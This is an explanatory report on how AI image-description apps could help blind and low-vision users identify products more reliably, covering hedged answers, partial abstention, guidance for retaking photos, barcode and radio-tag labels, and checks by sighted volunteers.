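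The user usually knows better than the assistant how much a wrong answer would matter. An answer such as "probably Sprite, but I can't see the name" lets the user decide whether the evidence is good enough. This is a strong argument for letting the assistant infer brands, provided that it adds "probably" when it is more likely to be wrong.

It is unclear whether current models express doubt when they are likely to be wrong. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. With a second AI judge, the rates were lower but the companies ranked in the same order. The researchers didn't count hedges in correct answers, so a model with a high figure may just hedge more in general. Stated confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' questions about brands and other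 subjects.

### Separating what is read from what is inferred

For the cut-off detergent bag, a useful answer would be "I can read 'Tid' and 'DS'. This is probably Tide PODS." The user then knows the likely brand and that part of the name was missing.

A prompt alone may not produce this, since strict instructions did not stop Li and colleagues' models from inventing text. Training is more promising because it taught a small model to leave gaps for hidden letters in documents. An app could also ask for the visible letters and the brand in separate conversations. None of these experiments tested answers that combine the letters and the brand on packaging.

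This means users have to listen longer or ask more questions. *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports on a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave lengthy answers instead of the specific information users needed. Several people in the diary study avoided follow-up questions because they took too long or were awkward to speak aloud in public. An app could limit the problem by giving the brand in one short sentence and mentioning the letters only when some are missing.

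### Leaving out only the doubtful part

Garg and colleagues recommend partial abstention, in which a model withholds the uncertain parts of a caption and keeps the rest. One way is to generate several captions and compare them. Suppose five captions of a tin all include the same company and "canned fruit", but "peaches" appears in three and "pears" in two. The assistant could name the company and report that it can't tell which fruit is inside. For the woman whose husband is allergic to peaches, that answer would be much more useful than a full caption or a refusal.

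Comparing repeated answers takes several times as much computing, and it works only if the model's mistakes vary. If the model wrongly writes "peaches" in all five captions, the user is falsely reassured. Using different models may help, but three of the four models that Garg and colleagues tested called the Sprite Zero box Pepsi. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are consistent, which suggests that the method could become less useful as models improve.

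Prompting a model to abstain is easier but unreliable. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier test on similarly poor photographs in which the best such prompt reached an accuracy of only 0.78. They consider partial abstention promising for captions but did not test it.

### Taking another photograph

A slightly different picture can supply the missing evidence, as it did when the whole "M" of Mucinex came into view. Kelly and colleagues found that when one of the 12 best models failed within a group of four similar questions, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. This supports retaking a photograph only indirectly, because the questions didn't show the same object from different angles.

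In practice, users have difficulty knowing what to change in a photograph. Two-thirds of those who answered Garg and colleagues' question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part of the process. Most respondents needed two or three photographs, and nearly half needed two to four minutes, to get the information they wanted. Only six of the 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they knew why an app had rejected a picture.

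Be My AI can comment on a photograph after the user takes it. Of the 47 people who gave an opinion of this feature, 26 were positive and 21 were negative or mixed. One objected that reporting poor quality wasn't enough because "you have to tell someone how to fix it". "Turn the can slowly to the left" would be more helpful than "the image is unclear".

Live video could provide such directions sooner, for example by letting an assistant report that a name is cut off while the person is still holding the product. Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026) covers a Google feature that describes the view from an Android phone's camera for blind and low-vision users. But following even good directions requires a steady hand, and some survey respondents had other disabilities that made it hard to hold or aim a camera.

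### Barcodes and electronic labels

Scanning a barcode avoids most of the problems of recognising brands and reading labels. The app decodes a number and looks it up in a database, where canned pears and canned peaches normally have separate entries.

The database must contain the product, though, and an entry for a regional juice maker may be missing or out of date. A standard grocery barcode also doesn't usually give the expiry date. The user still has to find the barcode, which can be anywhere on the package. Seeing AI beeps to help people bring an object or barcode into view. Of the 41 survey respondents who described their experience with the beeps, 14 were positive and 27 were negative or mixed. One called the search "a game of hot and cold". Garg and colleagues did not measure how often a scan gave the right product.

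For prescriptions, some respondents used ScripTalk, which reads the details aloud from a radio tag on the container. Users don't have to aim a camera at small print, but the pharmacy has to supply the tag.

### Asking a person

Half of the respondents used volunteer or professional sighted interpreters to identify products at least once a week. Be My AI also lets users call a volunteer if the AI's answer isn't enough. A human check seems especially valuable for pictures because people and models tend to make different mistakes. On Kelly and colleagues' exam, people were most accurate on the vision questions, where models were least accurate.

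In the diary study, a participant asked whether some cheese had blue mould, and the app replied that none was visible. A friend nearby saw the mould.

The main drawbacks of asking a person to check are time and privacy. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 53% preferred to rely mostly on people when safety mattered most, but 56% preferred AI when personal privacy mattered most. Some were embarrassed to discuss personal matters with a stranger. Someone checking a tin of fruit has to read only a word or two and learns almost nothing about the user. A prescription label is harder, because it usually shows the patient's name next to the dose that needs checking.
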